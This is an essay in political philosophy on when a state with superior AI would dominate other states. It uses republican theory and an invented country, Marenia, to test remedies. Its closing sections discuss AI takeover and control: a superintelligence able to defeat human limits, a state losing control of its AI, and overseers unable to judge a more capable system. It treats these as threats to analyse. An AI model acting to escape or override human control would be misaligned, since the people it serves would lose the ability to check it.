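# Conditions under which a superior AI power would not dominate other states

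## What domination means and what a superior AI power is

In contemporary political philosophy, republicanism is the view that freedom means not living at another's mercy. On this view, a person is dominated, and therefore unfree, when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if the interference never happens. Most of the theory concerns individuals, such as slaves, or employees whom a boss can dismiss on a whim. But one state can also dominate another, and AI has made this a practical concern because two countries build nearly all of the most capable systems and other countries increasingly rely on those systems. What would such a country have to put in place for the others to count as free in relation to it?

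### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The law lets the master whip or confine the slave as he pleases, but this master mostly leaves the slave alone. Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture on two concepts of liberty set the terms of the modern debate, held that people are free in the "negative" sense to the extent that nobody interferes with what they choose. By that measure the slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that a slave who learns to read the master's moods and stay on his good side suffers less interference over the years. If freedom is non-interference, that slave becomes freer as he gets better at flattering his master.

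Republicans conclude that the measure is wrong. The slave is unfree because of the master's legal position, which is the same whether the master is mild or cruel on a given day. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) makes the point with Berlin's image of freedom as a set of open doors. Freedom as non-domination requires both that the doors be open and that there be no doorkeeper who can shut them at will, because anyone who walks through a door with such a doorkeeper does so only with the doorkeeper's permission.

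The example also applies to whole peoples. Imagine an empire that rules a colony without consulting anyone there, but rarely passes laws for it. After independence, the colony's own government passes more laws. Interference has increased, yet most people would still say the nation has become freer. In 1769, Joseph Priestley wrote of the lightly governed American colonies that the power that allowed England to make them pay one penny also allowed it to take "the last penny they have".

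In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) defines domination as subjection to a power of arbitrary interference. Interference means intentionally removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving or manipulating the chooser (a bluff threat counts as deception). A chip shortage that nobody engineered is therefore not domination. A power is arbitrary when those exposed to it do not control it, even if its holder is predictable and means no harm.

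Theorists disagree about what counts as control. On a procedural reading, power is controlled if it is bound by effective rules that everybody knows. On a democratic reading, which is Pettit's, the people exposed to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. A state's power can be controlled on the first reading but not on the second. For example, a government might publish clear criteria for cutting off foreign users of its AI and keep to them through every change of leadership, but have consulted nobody abroad when writing them.

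Some critics, starting with William Paley in 1785, think this account of domination is really about security. They argue that people want a low chance of interference, which a reliably kind master provides. Pettit replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a slave gains freedom only if his master becomes less of a master, not if he becomes a better person. The critics probably have a point when the chance of interference is tiny. It rarely is between states, since a stronger state's goodwill may end with the next election or coup.

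### Interference, invigilation, intimidation

Pettit uses the broader term "alien control" for the power a master has. Under alien control, one party's will governs what another does, and the other has no say over it. This control can work through interference, invigilation or intimidation, but only interference leaves much evidence.

One state can interfere with another by cutting off its access to AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a US licensing order in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A government could also leave the access in place and attach a penalty to a policy it dislikes, or use AI to feed another state's analysts fabricated evidence.

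Pettit uses the word "invigilation" for cases where a stronger party watches what a weaker one does and is ready to step in, but has no reason to while it likes the weaker party's choices. Suppose a small country's tax office and health ministry run on models in another state's data centers. That state can find out roughly what the models are used for and can suspend the service by order, but so far it has found nothing to object to. It has let through every decision the ministries have made when it could have interfered, which Pettit calls standby control.

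Satellite navigation offers a precedent. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski that possibility alone drove others to build their own systems. Europe, Russia and China now run Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, which together cost them tens of billions of dollars. European governments had been US allies for decades and already had access to GPS, but they still paid for a system that would not depend on US permission.

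Intimidation begins when the weaker party notices that a stronger one is watching and could interfere, and starts to limit its own choices in advance. For example, a cabinet might drop a draft law on the liability of foreign AI companies because ministers expect that it would delay export licenses for next year's chips, even though nobody has threatened this. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of a spouse who flatters a belligerent partner to prevent the next outburst. Intimidation is hard to document because the evidence is something that didn't happen, such as a vote on the dropped law. Any count of actual interference will therefore understate how much control a strong state has.

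### Influence that does not dominate

Pettit does not count influence through reasons as domination, nor interference that the affected party controls. If every influence counted as domination, no state could deal with a stronger one and stay free.

Influence through reasons covers argument, evidence, honest warnings, and offers that the other side can refuse. On Pettit's way of counting options, a reward that one can refuse leaves the existing options in place and adds a new one, doing the thing and taking the reward. An offer that one cannot refuse reduces freedom just as a penalty does, even if it is welcome.

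What a country would lose by refusing an offer is therefore decisive, and that can change while the offer stays the same. A state might offer cheap access to its best models to any country that adopts its technical standards. A country with workable alternatives can refuse and be no worse off than before. But if it accepts, and five years later its hospitals and banks run on those models, refusing to renew on the same terms would mean losing something it cannot do without.

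AI also makes it harder to distinguish giving reasons from manipulating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behavior to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. A finance ministry that takes advice from a foreign-built model may find it hard to tell whether the model is giving it reasons or manipulating it.

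Pettit takes his example of controlled interference from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the song of the Sirens, which lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. When he begged, they kept him tied. The sailors interfered with him but did not dominate him, because they were following his own instructions. In a more everyday example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with twenty-four hours' notice. Bob may refuse her tonight, but she can have the keys tomorrow if she still wants them.

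A parallel between states would be a country that asks a stronger one to monitor its electricity grid and shut down any segment that an intruder has entered. The shutdowns would be drastic interference, but not domination if the country set the terms and could end the arrangement. Andrea's case is a safer model than Ulysses's. Ulysses could do nothing while the ropes held, so his control depended entirely on his earlier order and the crew's loyalty in following it. A weaker state cannot count on such loyalty from a foreign power. It needs to be able to end the arrangement in practice, with a notice period short enough for it to endure.

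### Why the domination of a state matters

Pettit does not think that dominating a state is bad in itself, because a state is a corporate body. He objects to it because of its effect on the citizens. Citizens control their government when it has to act on terms they impose. If an outside power can block certain laws, the government also answers to that power on those laws. The citizens lose control to that extent, and their government imposes the outsider's will on them. For example, if voters want strict limits on automated welfare decisions, but ministers abandon the limits to keep a foreign supplier's government content, every claimant lives under a rule that the foreign government in effect chose.

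The outsider can bypass the government. Hamilton argues that social media algorithms already give company executives and other foreign parties the power to influence elections, and that national institutions are too slow and too confined to their own territory to hold them to account.

A free people is entitled only to what Pettit calls "sovereign liberties," the choices that all peoples could make at once without another's permission. This rules out attacking a neighbor or one-sidedly exploiting a shared fishing stock. Pettit also offers tests of how much protection these liberties need.

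Pettit also confines the claim to states that represent their people, because citizens under a dictator have no control for an outsider to take away. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, rejects this restriction. Gädeke argues that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people in their "constitutive power", which is roughly their power to found or remake their own political order. On this view, outsiders cannot justify such domination as a way of promoting individual freedom. The dispute matters in practice because many states that depend on foreign AI are not democracies, and on Pettit's view their governments have no such claim of their own. For anyone designing an arrangement, Gädeke's position has the clear advantage that the strong state does not get to decide whose government counts as representative.

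### What a superior AI power is

A superior AI power is a state or bloc, together with the companies under its law, whose AI capability far exceeds that of the states it deals with. An affected state is one whose choices that power can interfere with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) names the United States and China as the two jurisdictions where developers build frontier models, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind such models at about ninety percent. The term is relative, so either country is a superior AI power in relation to Portugal or Kenya, but the label fits less well between the two of them.

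A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot take back an open model, although it can open a closed one later. An export control is a legal rule that forbids supplying listed goods or technology to foreigners, or requires a government license to do so.

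The companies belong in the definition because they and governments have different powers, so a promise from only one of them doesn't protect an affected state from the other. A government can restrict exports of processors, control access to cloud computing or impose sanctions. A company allocates scarce capacity, writes the license terms and decides which countries to support, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) sets out.

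A superior AI power affects other states most visibly through its control of supply. US export controls have moved steadily closer to the user. From October 2022, the US tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A January 2025 rule extended controls to the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, though the next administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order applied controls to running models. This last step is probably the most serious for affected states, because a government that rents a model over the internet can lose it entirely if the seller turns hostile, whereas chips it has already bought keep working.

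Cyber capability extends a state's power further, to states that buy no foreign AI. Those states may also be less able to defend themselves without the best models. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested models on a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, completed it in one out of ten. Military uses would widen the gap further. Strategists expect coordinated drone swarms, better missile defenses and cyber operations that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, though much of this is still forecast.

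A state with a large economy can also impose sanctions, and firms cut off from the best models lose ground to competitors that still have them. Even where a substitute for a chip nominally exists, switching to it may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, which adds to other states' dependence. But the United States also relies heavily on Asian factories for memory and for making and packaging chips, so a few affected states have leverage too.

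Domination comes in degrees, which for Pettit depend partly on whether the power rests on a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or on a lasting asymmetry. The asymmetry in frontier AI looks lasting, because the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and very few governments can afford that for long.

### Supremacy as a strategy

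Some governments and strategists openly say they want this position. A White House order of January 2025 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The administration's AI action plan opens with a line from President Trump, reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, about "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists stronger ties with allies, the spread of US standards and continued technological dominance as aims of exporting American AI. In these texts, dominance means being far ahead, whereas domination in the philosophers' sense also requires a power to interfere that the others do not control.

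In a more radical version, the lead would become total. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Roughly, it holds that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress speeds up and the leader's margin grows. The leader turns that margin into weapons and industrial capacity, until it can easily neutralize its opponents' defenses. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. The doctrine assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI, which many experts doubt.

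Several people who reason this way have benevolent aims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn AI superiority into a durable advantage, and hopes for an "eternal 1991". Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. In return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology, they would get a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States will not interfere in their affairs.

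That is almost exactly the kindly master's offer. It guarantees non-interference, but the guarantor is the party whose power to interfere is the problem. Nobody could refuse the offer either, because in the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner expects the adversaries to know that coming to the table is their only option. The passage mentions nothing that would make the winner keep its promise afterwards.

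## Setting up the judgement

Whether a superior AI power dominates another state depends on the particular powers it has over particular choices, not on the size of its lead in AI. It may have great power over a country's hospitals and none over its schools. An assessment therefore begins by listing these powers. It must then set a threshold for how much protection a state needs to count as free. Philosophers disagree about this threshold, and where it is set affects the verdict on some ordinary arrangements.

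Marenia, an invented country of ten million people, illustrates both steps. All its figures are hypothetical. Its sixty public hospitals use a frontier AI model to sort incoming patients and check prescriptions. The tax office uses the same model to screen five million returns a year, and the cyber defense center uses it to watch the networks of three hundred public bodies. A company in a superior AI power runs the model in data centers there, and Marenia rents access over the internet for $180 million a year.

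### Who holds power over what

The inventory lists Marenia's supplier and the supplier's home government separately because each can act without the other. It also needs a third entry for a government acting through a company, because this is often quicker and more drastic than anything the government could do by itself. The US order that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 worked this way.

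The political theorist Frank Lovett, in *The Well-Ordered Republic*, counts the joint power of a group only if it is a "latent team", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains is a group whose members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. Without this limit, everybody would dominate everybody, because any group of agents could in principle combine against anyone. A law that obliges AI companies to obey licensing orders makes a government and its companies a latent team. Marenia's banks, cable makers and grain importers could also ruin the country if they all turned on it on the same day, but they stay off the list because nothing organizes them to do so.

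International bodies can belong on the list. Pettit names the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund among the agencies that might dominate a people, for example by threatening to withhold recognition or assistance. An agency that distributed access to AI would need an entry too, though its designers might easily forget to include it.

Whoever compiles the inventory also has to decide which states to include. Pettit would include only representative states, a restriction that Gädeke rejects. Even so, on Gädeke's reading of Pettit, an undemocratic government may still represent its people in a weaker sense if it is effective and not oppressive. A practical inventory would list every state that the power reaches and note each one's form of government separately, so that people on both sides of the dispute can use it.

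The choices that matter are the sovereign liberties, meaning those that every people could exercise at the same time without another's permission. Pettit doesn't list them. He expects a list to emerge "over the long haul of debate and compromise", so for now an assessor has to propose liberties and defend including them. Running hospitals, collecting taxes and defending one's own networks clearly qualify, because all peoples can do these things at the same time. Breaking into a neighbor's networks is not a sovereign liberty, and for Pettit neither is oppressing one's own people. Building a frontier model is harder to classify. If such models carry dangers that cross borders, a right for every state to build them without safeguards would not qualify, but a right to build them under common safety rules might.

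Access to someone else's model is not obviously a sovereign liberty, since sellers can normally choose their customers. Marenia's claim is to run its own hospitals without the seller's permission. A superior power that had never sold Marenia anything would leave that claim intact. But once the hospitals cannot operate without the model, a threat to stop selling it unless Marenia changes a law would heavily penalize Marenia for keeping that law.

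The last part of the inventory is the means of interference. For Marenia, these include a cut-off, a surcharge if it votes the wrong way, and a model altered to underrate certain intrusions. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also counts a credible threat to interfere. He adds that an agent has a power to interfere only if it knows it has the means. On that view, the superior power would not yet dominate Marenia through a remote shutdown function that everyone in the superior power had forgotten. The function should still be in the inventory, because someone could rediscover it.

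Marenia's inventory, with hypothetical figures, looks like this:

| Service | Sovereign liberty | Holders and means | How long it copes without the model | Time and cost to replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Running a health service on its own terms | Government: order a cut-off. Company: suspend, raise the price, swap the model | 10 days | 14 months, $400 million |
| Tax office | Raising revenue under its own laws | The same, and either could have the model altered to overlook certain firms | 60 days | 9 months, $120 million |
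| Cyber defense | Defending its own networks | The same, and either could withhold warnings or study the networks' weak points | 12 hours | 24 months, $700 million, with weaker protection afterward |

### How strong the hold is

*A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (Lovett 2010) offers the most systematic way to grade these entries. It defines domination as a condition that people or groups suffer to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. Domination is therefore more severe when dependence is greater, the imbalance of power is larger, or the power is more arbitrary. *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (Lovett 2016) sets out a remedy for each: better opportunities elsewhere, a smaller imbalance, and effective and reliable rules.

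A person depends on a relationship to the extent that they would be worse off leaving it. An employee who could live comfortably without the job does not depend on the boss, however capricious the boss is. In *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Cotton draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this. In a perfectly competitive labor market, employees can always find an identical job, so no boss dominates them, even one who torments them for fun.

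The market for frontier AI is nowhere near that. Replacing the model in all three services would cost Marenia $1.22 billion, nearly seven years of fees, and the cyber defense center would wait two years, though how to calculate such figures properly is a large question. Switching to a supplier in the other country that builds frontier models might be much cheaper, but Marenia would then depend on a different superior power. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls a similar situation "structural domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination. Workers who own neither land nor tools can choose their boss but must have one. An exit cost is therefore informative only if one also records which power, if any, the state would depend on after leaving.

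Marenia signed its contract willingly, but Lovett holds that consent does not make a dominating relationship free. He thinks people consent to give up some freedom when they cannot otherwise meet their basic needs, and that they count more things as basic needs when better-off people have more. A health minister is in much the same position when neighboring countries have halved their hospital waiting times with a foreign model. The minister could formally refuse the model, but few electorates would forgive it.

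The imbalance of power is the most disputed of the three factors. Marenia's fees make up 0.3 percent of its supplier's revenue, so losing them would barely affect the company. But suppose a Marenian factory makes a fifth of the world's supply of a coating for chipmaking machines. If Marenia and the superior power could hurt each other about equally, would the superior power still dominate Marenia?

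Lovett used to think that domination required unequal power. An example from Andreas Schmidt changed his mind. In it, two equally good gunslingers meet where there is no law. Each can kill the other at will, so Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other. MacRae disputes this conclusion in *Does domination require unequal power?*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacRae grants that each gunslinger depends on the other's arbitrary will but holds that the complaint against masters and tyrants was always about unequal status.

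The dispute doesn't matter much for Marenia, because both sides agree that each gunslinger is exposed to the other, and a country that keeps its hospitals open by threatening a coating embargo is in the same position. Its leverage still belongs in the inventory, because Pettit treats a power to interfere as weaker when using it brings cost, difficulty or opposition, and a credible embargo brings all three. But an assessor should avoid counting the same fact twice, since much of a supplier's power over a customer is the customer's exit cost.

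Lovett's definition also has a gap. It requires a social relationship, by which he means a strategic one, where each side's best course depends on what the other does. Cotton imagines a factory that will dump waste on a neighboring farm whatever the farmer does. The two have no strategic relationship, so on Lovett's definition the factory does not dominate the farmer. By the same reasoning, a superior power that routinely searched a small state's networks, whatever that state did, would not dominate it. Pettit's definition does not require a strategic relationship, so it is the better guide to which powers go on the list, while Lovett's factors are more useful for grading them.

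### When power stops being arbitrary

The standard for non-domination depends on the meaning of the third factor, arbitrariness. *What counts as arbitrary power?* (Lovett, 2012) defends the procedural reading, on which power is not arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules constrain it. Lovett imagines a society in which one group holds most of the power. The other groups cannot challenge it, so they demand only a written code of its privileges, with independent judges to enforce it impartially. The powerful group agrees because it will write the rules to suit itself. Lovett thinks the other groups suffer less domination afterward. In 2010 he accepted that apartheid might in principle have stopped being domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, although it would have remained oppressive.

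In his earlier work, from the 1990s, Pettit wrote instead that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests that those exposed to it avow or would readily avow. He later wrote that those people must control the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism regards this move from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" as a gain in clarity with no real change of view. But other philosophers still defend the version about interests, which can give a different verdict from the version about control.

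A hypothetical export rule shows the differences. The superior power's legislature passes it without consulting anyone abroad. Under the rule, a foreign government loses access to frontier models within 48 hours if its networks fail a published security standard. An independent court enforces the rule, officials have no discretion, and for ten years they apply it equally to friends and rivals.

On Lovett's account, this power is hardly arbitrary, because Marenia knows exactly what it must do to keep its access and doesn't need to flatter anyone.

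If the test is whether something forces the power to track Marenia's interests, the rule fails as it stands. The security standard may well protect Marenian patients, but nothing requires the legislature to consider them, and it could as easily have written a standard that only its own security firms can meet. The rule would pass if the statute required the regulator to weigh the interests that affected states declare, and if the court could strike down a standard set without regard to them.

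On Pettit's later account, even that is not enough. The legislature could repeal the duty to weigh foreign interests, and until then its own country's judges would decide whether the regulator had met it. For the rule to satisfy this account, the affected states would need to share in writing and amending the standard, and be able to start a review themselves.

Lovett is right that the strict rule improves on an official's whim. Marenia can plan around it, and no single minister can use it to settle a grudge. But the legislature that wrote the rule can still change it without anyone else's consent. The US rule of January 2025 on model parameters lasted only four months. Lovett requires that constraints survive a wide range of changes in circumstances, and a rule that any new majority can repeal hardly meets that requirement. To meet it, someone other than the rule's author must be able to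 keep the rule in force, which brings the procedural account much closer to one based on control.

The account based on interests is hard to apply because someone has to decide what Marenia's interests are. If the superior power's regulator decides, Marenia has a conscientious master. If Marenia decides and the regulator must comply, Marenia has control. The account gives little guidance on arrangements between these two.

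It is also unclear how much control is enough. Critics point out that an individual citizen has no meaningful control over a modern state, and that if Pettit settles for a "fair share" of control, he brings a moral notion into what he meant as a factual test. The problem is smaller between states, because there are fewer than two hundred of them and each can hold a seat, a vote or a key. Marenia still cannot claim sole control over another country's export law, because it would then hold arbitrary power itself. Pettit's model for citizens requires only that the state act on terms that everyone who claims no special status goes along with imposing on it. Applied to states, this means that the affected states and the superior power set the limits on roughly equal terms, and that the affected states can enforce them.

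That seems the right threshold between states, with published rules counting as partial progress toward it, but it does not measure justice as a whole. Cotton describes a polluter who is legally required to accept a regulated price for polluting less. The neighboring farmer is no longer at the polluter's mercy but still has to pay for clean land. Similarly, a treaty could free Marenia from domination and still leave it paying too much for access.

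### Looking a stronger state in the eye

Even with control as the standard, someone has to say how much protection is enough. Pettit thinks no abstract metric can settle this, and he relies on intuitive tests.

Pettit's eyeball test applies to individuals. People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without having reason for fear or deference because of the others' power to interfere. In his 2026 paper, Pettit explains that the test concerns whether people have good reason for fear or deference, regardless of how they feel. A timid person may cringe before someone who has no power over them, and a brave slave may stare down the master. He also says that protection has to be adequate, not absolute. People may need no protection against trivial penalties, and social norms or the fear of ostracism will sometimes restrain a richer neighbor without help from the law.

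The tough-luck test applies to citizens and their own government. Suppose the government puts a prison in a neighborhood. If it acts on terms that citizens jointly impose, the residents can regard the decision as bad luck, much like a natural misfortune. They can't regard it that way if they have reason to see hostility or bias behind it.

Pettit proposes the straight-talk test for states. The representatives of different countries should be able to deal frankly with one another, with nobody forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" and nobody entitled to speak as a master. Hard bargaining is allowed. Pettit rightly admits that this test is less vivid and persuasive than the eyeball test for individuals. Diplomats are skilled at sounding frank, and a defiant foreign minister can talk straight on behalf of a thoroughly dominated country. The test works better if, as with the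 eyeball test, one looks at whether representatives have good reason to be cautious. For example, one could ask whether Marenia's foreign minister has good reason to call the health minister before voting against the superior power at the United Nations.

Pettit designed the tough-luck test for citizens, but it is also useful between states for judging single decisions under an existing arrangement. Suppose a joint licensing board turns Marenia down. Marenia can call the refusal tough luck if Marenia helped to write the criteria and the board has refused larger countries on the same grounds. It cannot do so if the refusal comes a week after an awkward vote and only the superior power knows the criteria.

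Outsiders can observe another sign of adequate control, which is that the dominator has become "ignorable". Effert discusses this idea of Lovett's in *Lovett*, a review of *The Well-Ordered Republic*. Some husbands may still want to stop their wives from working, but once the law and public opinion restrain them well enough, employers stop considering this when they hire married women. Effert notes that being ignorable indicates adequate control but does not define it. For Marenia, the equivalent of the employers would be insurers, lenders and hospital planners. If insurers charge Marenian hospitals extra for the risk of a politically motivated cut-off, the superior power is not ignorable. European governments did not find the United States ignorable when they paid for their own satellite navigation system.

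These tests help an assessor recognize success or failure, but they are little help in deciding what to build. A licensing board, a spare data center and a treaty might all let Marenia's diplomats speak more freely, and the straight-talk test can't be used to choose between them.

### If the superior power turned hostile

Pettit holds that some benefits, such as pleasure, require only that things actually go well. Others must be robust, meaning that they would continue even if other people became indifferent or hostile. He counts freedom as non-domination among the robust benefits, so an assessor has to ask what would happen to other states' freedom if the superior power's will changed.

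If the superior power's wishes turned hostile tomorrow, what would stop it, and who could set that in motion? This change-of-will question breaks down into four checks:

1. What would stop the interference?
2. Who can trigger it?
3. How fast does it work?
4. What does it cost the affected state to use it?

Pettit's demand also covers changes in what the weaker party wants. Marenia might be safe as long as it wants what the superior power wants. An assessor should therefore repeat the checks, supposing that Marenia has elected a government with very different plans.

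The superior power's possible changes of will matter even when they seem remote. The political scientist Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only black children. Many people would say that he dominates the white children less, and an ally of the superior power might likewise feel safe, reasoning that only adversaries have ever lost access. But the superior power decides who counts as an adversary, and the order of June 2026 cut off government users in allied countries. The black children do have more to fear from the bully, and Marenia's risk may be lower than a rival's. That is a good reason to help the rival first, but it doesn't show that Marenia is free.

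The obstacle has to lie outside the superior power's own will. Pettit holds that only external checks reduce domination, such as those that remove the option of interfering or make it too unattractive to consider. A company's usage policy is therefore not enough, and neither is a president's promise. Suppose Marenia's contract forbids the supplier to suspend service without cause, and Marenia can sue for breach in the supplier's home courts. The contract is then an obstacle for the company but not for its home government, whose licensing orders override private contracts.

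Arrangements that look solid often fail the second check. Suppose courts may overturn a licensing order, but only the company that receives the order may appeal. Marenia could not appeal, so its hospitals would depend on whether a foreign firm thought 0.3 percent of its revenue was worth a dispute with its own government.

How fast a remedy must be depends on how long a service can cope without it. If a court needs 90 days to issue a provisional ruling, it is too slow for every service in Marenia's inventory, even the tax office, which can cope for 60 days. A panel that could restore service in five days would protect the tax office and the hospitals if the company obeyed it, but not the cyber defense center, which can cope for only 12 hours. For the center, Marenia would need a backup it can switch on itself, such as a standby model on its own hardware that takes over within six hours.

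A remedy gives a state little protection against demands that would cost it less than using the remedy. Suppose that invoking the panel costs Marenia $50 million in lawyers' fees, disrupted services and lost goodwill. If the superior power demands a concession that would cost Marenia $30 million, giving in is cheaper than resisting. The cost of a remedy is therefore a rough measure of how much a hostile power can extract under threat, though a government that fears further demands may resist the first one on principle. Pettit often writes that peoples may need resources as well as protection, and a shared fund that paid these costs would be one such resource.

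The question sets a demanding standard, and some critics suspect that no greatly superior power could ever meet it. That objection needs a separate answer, but the standard does not require hostile interference to be physically impossible. A parent is always physically able to harm a child, yet laws against abuse still reduce the parent's power because a parent who harms the child risks punishment.

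### A threshold, with degrees below it

Domination comes in degrees. Lovett's definition allows for this with the phrase "to the extent that", and Marenia is less exposed if it can get a remedy in five days than if it has to wait 90. The standing of a free person or people is more like a threshold. Once protection is good enough to remove any reason for fear or deference, more protection doesn't change that standing. An assessor therefore needs to grade each entry in the inventory and also give the state an overall pass or fail.

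If the weakest entry allows more than trivial interference, it should decide the verdict instead of the average grade. Suppose that Marenia's hospitals and tax office are secure but its cyber defense is not. A hostile power can threaten the cyber defense service to make Marenia change a tax law or its vote at the United Nations. Using the weakest entry also fits a criticism in *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025) that Lovett treats freedom too exclusively as a property of choices and leaves out the freedom of persons. A state that is secure in most of its choices may still have to avoid offending a power that could interfere with the rest.

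Few real arrangements will meet this standard. Pettit says that people may have to aim for an approximation to ideal popular control within states in the meantime, and the same allowance seems reasonable between states. The grades help us judge which of two failing arrangements is worse and what to repair first. Marenia currently fails on all three services. It should start with cyber defense, where it has the least time to react and would pay the most for a replacement.

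## Whether great superiority rules out a pass from the start

Marenia fails the change-of-will question today, though a standby model and a fast joint panel would help. Some arguments imply that nothing could help enough, because a state far stronger than all the others dominates them whatever it signs, since nobody outside can make it keep its agreements. Designing limits, courts or inspections for a superior AI power would then achieve little. The only remedies would be to shrink its lead or put a government above it.

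### A policeman with nobody above it

Pettit himself provides one such argument. He describes a benevolent state strong enough to police the whole world, so that no government dares to bully its neighbors. He thinks this state would be the least constrained dominator of all. Unlike a regional bully, it would not have to worry about how stronger states would react, because there would be none.

Suppose a superior AI power guards every country's networks for free, and successful intrusions into Marenia's three hundred public bodies fall from forty a year to two. Marenia now suffers much less interference, but the superior power can read and change everything on those networks, and Marenia could never keep it out.

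The policeman is the kindly master on a world scale. The example doesn't show that other states could never control it.

### Equal power or a world state

Wood (2015) argues in *Republican International Relations* that domination between states cannot be remedied without a world government. Wood takes two remedies for domination from Pettit's early work. "Reciprocal power" makes the parties equal enough for each to defend itself, while "constitutional provision" sets an authority over all of them. Wood argues that reciprocal power cannot work between states, and that constitutional provision would require a world government.

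Making states equal without encouraging wars would require giving each one defenses that are useless for attack. Andrew Fletcher suggested forts in passes, which can stop an army but can't be used to invade. Wood replies that a country with impregnable forts could send its tanks abroad without fearing for its own territory. Cyber defense is even harder to limit to defensive use, because much of the research behind it is equally useful to attackers. A frontier model that can find vulnerabilities in Marenia's networks can find them in anyone else's, so giving one to every government would also spread the means of attack.

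Military equality alone would not prevent domination, because a rich country could still threaten an embargo or let poorer countries undercut one another to attract its corporations' factories. Full equality would require breaking up the largest countries, and Wood points out that this would dominate any citizens who wanted to keep their country whole.

Wood also rejects Kant's proposal of a league that states join and leave freely, and in which none may coerce another. Even if every state joined and was sincerely committed to republican principles, Wood argues, nothing would compel a strong member to keep to them. It might lose prestige by breaking them, which gives weaker members some protection, but Wood thinks they would still be in much the same position as a slave whose master allows great latitude.

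However, Wood's remedy, a global state with its own police, undermines the claim that great superiority is itself the problem. Such a state would be much stronger than most of its members. Wood thinks it need not dominate them, because they would have equal rights and an effective way to contest its decisions. If so, weak parties can control a very strong one, and their freedom comes from that control rather than from equal power.

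Wood's category of a global state is also very broad. It includes any union that its members cannot leave at will, or in which they may lawfully coerce one another. A treaty body that could penalize its members only over AI exports would arguably qualify, although few people would call it a world government. Wood gives good reasons to distrust voluntary promises between unequal states, but the argument does not rule out a narrow authority with real powers.

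### Kind owners and their pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since worked on how to build a friendly superintelligence, a machine that is far more capable than humans in nearly every domain but treats them well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would still be unfree under such a machine, just as pets are under a kind owner.

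Sparrow starts from the idea that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if that power is "hostage to reason". The government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any human attempt to limit it. People would then be safe from it only if it did not want to harm them, and even if it were certain never to want to, it would still be able to. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the machine's design made it unable to act against them, and doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence.

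This argument only partly carries over to states, because no state can defeat every attempt to control it. States have weak spots that Sparrow's machine would not have. Even the United States depends on Asian chip factories. Its government also needs soldiers, engineers and officials to carry out its orders, and some of them might refuse. Foreigners can lobby its legislators and sue its companies.

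A state could come to resemble that machine, though. It might use AI to replace the people whose cooperation it needs, so that nobody carrying out an order to cut off Marenia's hospitals could refuse it. It might also lose control of its AI. Its citizens would then be pets too, and an agreement between governments would not bind the AI that held the power.

### When overseers can no longer judge

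Control can also fail while the stronger party can still be stopped, if nobody can tell whether it needs stopping. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always implicitly assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds.

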